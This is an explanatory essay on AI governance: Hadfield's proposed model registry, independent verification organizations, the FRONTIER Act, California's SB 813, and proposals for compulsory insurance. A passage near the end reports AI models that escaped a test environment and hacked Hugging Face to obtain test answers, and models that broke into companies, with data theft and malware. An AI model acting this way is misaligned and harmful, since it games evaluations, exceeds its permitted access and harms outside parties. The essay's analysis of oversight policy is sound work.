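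In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly mentioned removing a model from the register only as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. On those terms, any honest developer could register and stay registered, which is different from having a licence. By December, however, Hadfield was saying that the government could refuse registration, or withdraw it after discovering vulnerabilities, and the 2026 article allows suspension when officials detect serious enough risks. A developer would then have to keep its model below some level of risk to go on selling it. This is an unwritten safety requirement, and it makes registration a licence that every developer gets automatically and the government can take away. Hadfield doesn't set out what evidence would justify a suspension or how a developer could contest one.

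Existing law also uses the word "registration" loosely. Hadfield and colleagues cited laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens as a familiar example of registration, but in the United States these laboratories must also undergo security assessments, follow rules for handling the pathogens and accept inspections.

### Objections

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Bengio and colleagues put the improvement at 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 4 × 10²⁵ after one year and 6.4 × 10²⁴ after three, about a sixteenth of the original amount. Hadfield always expected the threshold to change, and writes that a registry would give government a base from which to regulate smaller models if necessary. But the registry would not cover models below the threshold, so government would need other sources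 to find out that the threshold was too high. The lower threshold that McKernon and colleagues set for high-risk subjects only partly solves this problem. They hope that tests of what a model can do will eventually supplement or replace measures of size.

Companies may also object to the paperwork. Hadfield replies that a developer should know these things about its own model anyway, and that writing them down is good practice. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register similar models as a family and update the entries twice a year. A new version would need a full entry only if it was substantially larger or more capable than earlier ones, or came out some years after them. For example, if the largest model in a family took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a version that took 2.3 × 10²⁶ would be 15 percent larger, which is below their suggested margin of 20 percent. They criticized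 a September 2024 US proposal for quarterly reports, saying these would put constant pressure on companies.

The registry's confidentiality is harder to defend. Hadfield and colleagues complained that it was "not democratically legitimate" for only the companies to see what they were building, but under their plan the public would see little more than before. Hadfield replies that tax authorities also see accounts that the public does not, and that other laws can require publication. Secrecy protects trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the registry's staff understand what they read. This matters because Hadfield's case for the registry rests partly on the expertise the staff would gain.

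### Where registration stands

The United States came closest to the proposal with the executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. No existing model had reached that threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024. Hadfield called the order a step towards registration, but noted that it did not ban the sale or use of unreported models. Trump repealed the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement.

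Canada did not adopt the idea either. In January 2024, Hadfield urged a parliamentary committee to create a mandatory registry quickly, pointing out that the government's AI bill had already spent more than 500 days in Parliament. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended a year later.

China announced a registry of algorithms in 2021. McKernon and colleagues say it is mainly meant to manage AI's effect on public opinion. They describe the EU's register of high-risk systems as mostly a list of contacts.

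New York has opened registration for large frontier developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Hadfield would instead register each model, and would keep confidential some of what New York requires developers to publish.

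The federal government has used something like an off-switch without a registry. The Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from June 12 to July 1, 2026. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had set up a voluntary framework for giving officials early access to new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

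Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had suggested in 2023 that a registry could begin under existing laws such as export controls, possibly run by the Commerce Department. There is no evidence that their proposal influenced these events. A registry would have given officials regular information about the models before they acted, but it would not have settled when a model is dangerous enough to withdraw. Hadfield leaves that for the government to work out as it learns more.

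## Independent verification in the bills and laws of 2026

Hadfield's private regulators appear in legislation as independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that check AI systems against safety outcomes that government sets. Several American states and Congress took up the idea in 2025 and 2026, and their bills differ most on whether an AI developer must hire an IVO or may choose to. Hadfield and Clark's original model requires every firm in the regulated industry to buy oversight.

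### From a workshop to a bill

In April 2024 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, whose first director was Hadfield, asked 33 experts how regulatory markets could work in practice. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, the resulting 2025 report found that governments needed clearer goals for safe AI and more technical expertise, the market needed licensing and insurance, and the approach needed testing in pilot projects.

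Fathom, an American nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, turned the idea into model legislation. Hadfield has been a senior adviser to Fathom since 2025 and is a part-time visiting researcher at Google, according to Hadfield's CV (2026). Writing as a Fathom fellow, Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that government authorizes and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball used this reward to create demand for private regulators, where Hadfield and Clark had relied on a legal duty.

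In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom also says companies would "opt in" to its model to get a trusted signal of safety and "legal clarity".

### California's voluntary law

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, began as a bill of this kind. An early version would have had the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified system injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, presented this approach as their own proposal in *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

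Legislators later dropped the presumption. On August 24, 2026 they also dropped a planned state commission and a requirement for the state to develop safety standards. The software industry association BSA welcomed these changes but still called the framework premature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO must have technical expertise and be independent of the companies it assesses. It may charge them market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is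 "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The law sets criteria for IVOs but no safety outcomes for AI systems. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and metrics, so private bodies will still decide much of what counts as safe, a problem Hadfield and Clark call the democratic deficit. The law also gives developers little reason to pay for an assessment, since it neither requires one nor offers a liability shield in return. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, panellists at its February 2026 workshop in Paris, where Hadfield gave a keynote, said that industry demand for independent checks was still too weak and that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest. The law will probably do little to change that.

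Other states have tried different incentives. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) says that Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it. An Ohio bill would give verified developers the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

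### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill comes closer to Hadfield's original model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. They had earlier published a broader discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

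The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to register with the government each year, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and pay for an annual audit of whether it followed that plan. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an IVO, which would judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were good enough.

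A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain which tests and metrics it would use, how it would get problems corrected and how it would keep its methods up to date.

The IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was responding to the recommendations, and the IVO would have a week to say whether the response was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

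The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary would have to state the grounds for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Hadfield's model registry had an off-switch but none of these procedures.

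The table compares the bill and the California law with Hadfield and Clark's model.

| | Hadfield and Clark's model | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a checker | Every firm in the regulated industry | Very large frontier developers | Nobody |
| Who licenses or designates it | The government of each jurisdiction | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Government Operations Agency |
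| Required outcome | Metrics or principles chosen by government | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | None |
| What the checker can do | Write rules, inspect and, if authorized, fine | Inspect, recommend, report and refer emergencies | Whatever its client agrees to |
| What developers gain | A choice of regulators | Relief from overlapping state laws | An audit they can cite in court |
| How a checker can lose its status | Its clients miss the required outcome | Models it verified fall short, its methods become obsolete, or it loses its independence | Poor work, conflicts of interest or misleading statements |

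The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, and requires only that the developer's safeguards be good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, an expected loss of ten lives, and its developer expects it to save 100 lives by speeding up medical research. One IVO might accept that estimate and pass the model, while another might fail it because it considers the medical benefits too speculative to count. Both would be applying the same standard, which is hardly more precise than "fair". The Under Secretary could narrow the standard through regulations or by rejecting an applicant's methods, but would need people able to judge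 those methods.

An IVO would also have less power than one of Hadfield's private regulators. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that do not hire an IVO, deny it access or fail to file reports. It leaves the question of when a developer must fix a problem to later regulations. Fathom supports the bill but wants government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

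Developers would gain some protection from other regulators. States could not impose their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and the sponsors cite the Illinois law as an example of such rules. The emergency procedure would also become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary does not mention protecting developers from lawsuits.

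### Hadfield's case for mandatory verification

In three opinion articles in 2026, Hadfield presented verification as a partnership between government and private experts. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, published on Fathom's site in April, Hadfield and Freedman wrote that only government can make value choices with democratic legitimacy, set minimum requirements that bind every company, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw the licences of private overseers. Private bodies can supply technical knowledge and new methods, but self-regulation may weaken political support for binding rules by giving the appearance of accountability.

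The April article still relied mainly on incentives. Verification would strengthen a developer's defence in court, insurers could charge verified developers less, and large customers could insist on it. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner in June, Hadfield supported voluntary markets for "everyday but serious risks", such as a chatbot that might steer a teenager toward self-harm, but called catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional". The 2019 proposal required firms to buy oversight for ordinary risks as well.

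Hadfield also argued that Congress should not simply give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, because "the tests don't exist yet". A few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do the best independent work with whatever access companies allow them. As in 2019, Hadfield expects the field to grow if the law requires companies to buy oversight.

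The lack of tests also makes it hard to license IVOs. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan was "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection. No applicant could prove this if nobody can yet say how much testing is enough. The first licences would have to rest on expert judgment, as in Hadfield and Clark's red-teaming example, and the bill provides for expert panels to advise on them.

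Hadfield called verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves", which describes the goal better than it describes the bill that followed in July. Under the bill, an IVO assesses the developer's plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards. It may test models in doing so, but much of the assessment resembles the management-based regulation that Hadfield and Clark criticize in Europe. The main difference is that an IVO could lose its licence if the models it verified proved inadequately protected.

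*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) made the case for independent verification again in Fortune in August, after AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier, after a contractor's mistake gave a test system internet access. One break-in involved data theft and another involved malware. Meta also disclosed an incident.

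The public learned of these events only because the companies reported them, and Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would otherwise have found out. The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem without IVOs. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of learning of them. But this requirement would not have helped while Anthropic was unaware of its own incidents. An IVO with access to test records might have found them sooner if it knew what to look for.

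### Who should choose and pay the verifier?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, agrees that private experts could judge AI safety better than government can, but objects to letting developers choose and pay those experts. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

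Hadfield and Clark reply that a lenient private regulator would lose its licence. Weil answers that this requires a public body with enough expertise to question the verifiers' technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If government had such a body, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, so they would not have to discover every problem themselves. But so few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years that each would be an important client. If six developers divided their business equally among three IVOs, losing one client would cost an IVO half its income from this work. The government could assign IVOs to developers instead, which would remove the developer's choice but also much of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods.

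The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. A careless IVO could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. This protection may encourage companies to enter a risky new business, but it strengthens Weil's objection, since an IVO has little of its own money at stake.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess a developer's safety, set the premium, demand improvements and pay for any harm the policy covered. Weil's model is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe. Product makers now pay for its tests, but buyers want the tests to be strict because they are usually the ones at risk. AI, however, may harm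 people who never chose to use it. Hugging Face, for instance, was not taking part in OpenAI's test.

Insurance works best for harms that an insurer can afford to cover. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year, and an insurer that charged much less would lose money over time. If the developer also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss rises by $100 million a year. But an insurer with $10 billion could pay no more than that, so the catastrophe would add only about $1 million a year to its expected costs and little to the premium.

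Weil acknowledges this limit. He proposes that insurers be required to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that government monitor risks that premiums do not reflect. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Weil's claim that government could supervise the insurers without expertise in AI holds only for ordinary harms. For the extreme risks that most concern the FRONTIER Act's supporters, his plan would need public experts too.

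Hadfield and Freedman had already argued in April that insurers cannot price AI risks until government sets clear liability standards, though they noted that existing negligence law supplies much of what is needed. Their Fortune article, published ten days after Weil's essay, does not mention the essay but partly answers it. They write that insurers have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic risks, and that verification would provide one. They therefore expect verification to come before insurance.

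Weil thinks insurers could start now by hiring the same specialists as an IVO would. Insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. The two plans are compatible, and Weil suggests amending the FRONTIER Act to add compulsory insurance. That would give someone other than the developer a financial reason to want a strict assessment, an incentive missing from Hadfield's model.

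### Whether these laws will date quickly

In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) argued that laws like California's "become outdated almost immediately". Checking frontier models is also expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 of AI computing, which OpenAI paid for. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but only 0.004 percent of the $10 billion a developer must have spent to need an IVO under the federal bill.

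Fathom answers that the FRONTIER Act does not write any testing method into law. IVOs could change their methods as the science improved, and would lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. California's law does not prescribe tests either, and requires the agency to review its criteria regularly.

Both schemes would still start slowly. California's agency has until 2028 just to publish its criteria. The federal rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO once the first suitable licence was issued. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and that licence was issued as soon as the rules were due, the duty would begin in mid-2028.

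The federal bill also covers only developers and models above set thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. Developers need less computing power each year to reach the same level of capability, so a company might eventually build a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds and does not need an IVO. Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.
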